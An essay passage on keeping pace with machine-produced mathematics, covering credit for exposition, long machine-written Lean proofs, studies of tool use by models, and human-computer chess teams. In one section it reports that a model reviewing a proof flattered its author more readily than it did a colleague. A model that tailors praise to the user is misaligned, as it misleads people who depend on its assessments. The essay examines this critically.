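Bessis thinks the main problem is that explaining earns so little credit. He says mathematicians privately value good definitions and clear exposition, but give the best jobs to whoever proves the hardest theorems. G. H. Hardy dismissed exposition as "work for second-rate minds". Rewarding proofs over exposition did little harm while proving a hard theorem usually required inventing good concepts. If a machine can prove the theorem without those concepts, it gets the credit, and someone else still has to find them.

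Bessis's example is Maryna Viazovska's work on the densest way to pack equal spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. A community project had spent years turning it into well-organized Lean code when the company Math Inc released an automatically written version of about 200,000 lines. The code was correct, but other mathematicians couldn't easily reuse it. According to Bessis, this left little credit for doing the job properly, and one Lean expert advised young people to choose less high-profile projects.

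Bessis also imagined a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The real one was more than eight times as long, but people began to shorten and explain it within days. This is weak evidence against the idea that nobody tidies machine-written proofs, because the theorem is the most famous in mathematics and some of the people doing the work were employees of the company whose model had helped to prove it. Bessis's warning applies better to far less interesting theorems. Sanderson's proposal to give academic credit for explanations would help with those, though such changes are slow.

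### Explanations from the system being explained

People who can't read everything can have AI explain it, but they then risk depending on the system they are trying to understand. The two-page proof's author and a colleague each asked ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to criticize it. Both copies eventually approved the proof, but the author's gave compliments more readily, while the colleague's more readily pointed out where the proof should be more precise. Neither person could have known from one conversation that the same model would give the other a different impression of the proof.

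In that case, both people could read the proof themselves. Someone who can't read it is in a much worse position, because a misleading explanation may be as pleasant to read as a good one. Asking a model from another company helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes, which is hard to be sure of when both models learned from much the same text. A better safeguard is to use the explanation to predict a new case and then check the prediction, but this takes time, and people turned to the explanation because they were short of it.

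### When machines use notation too

Many arguments for cognitive tools compare people who have the tool with people who don't, but judging whether people can keep pace also requires a comparison with machines that use tools. Language models write out intermediate steps, run code and check proofs in Lean, for much the same reasons that people use paper. If a new notation let people read six times as fast but also let machines produce six times as much, readers would be no closer to keeping up.

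Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, sees signs of this shift in test scores. Among models from 2023 and early 2024, a single underlying factor accounted for 92% of the variation on four tests, so a model that did well on one usually did well on the others. Among models released from September 2024 onwards, it accounted for 64%. Krakauer attributes the drop to newer models handing over some of their reasoning to tools. Current models clearly do rely on tools, but the later group had only four models and the analysis didn't measure tool use, so this explanation is more of a suggestion than a finding.

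Some aids may still help people more than machines. For example, turning Norman's number game into tic-tac-toe helps people but not programs. Machines that use compact notation may also write shorter proofs, which would help anyone who has learned the notation.

Chess is the best-known case of people and machines working as a team. In 1998, the year after he lost to the computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Having the same aid apparently removed most of Kasparov's advantage. In 2005, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any mix of people and programs, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machine mattered more than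 the strength of the player or the machine.

For some years, people cited that tournament as evidence that a human with a computer would always beat a computer alone. That advantage had largely disappeared by the late 2010s. As programs improved, a person who overruled one was increasingly likely to be wrong. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days to think, nearly every game now ends in a draw.

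Human-computer chess teams therefore had an edge for roughly ten to twenty years, and the 2005 result no longer holds. But the tournaments measured who won, not how well the players understood the game. An amateur could help a team win by knowing which program to trust in which kind of position, without being able to explain the winning move. Conversely, players today can study with programs far stronger than those of 2005, so they may understand chess better than anyone did then, even though they can add almost nothing to a program's play.
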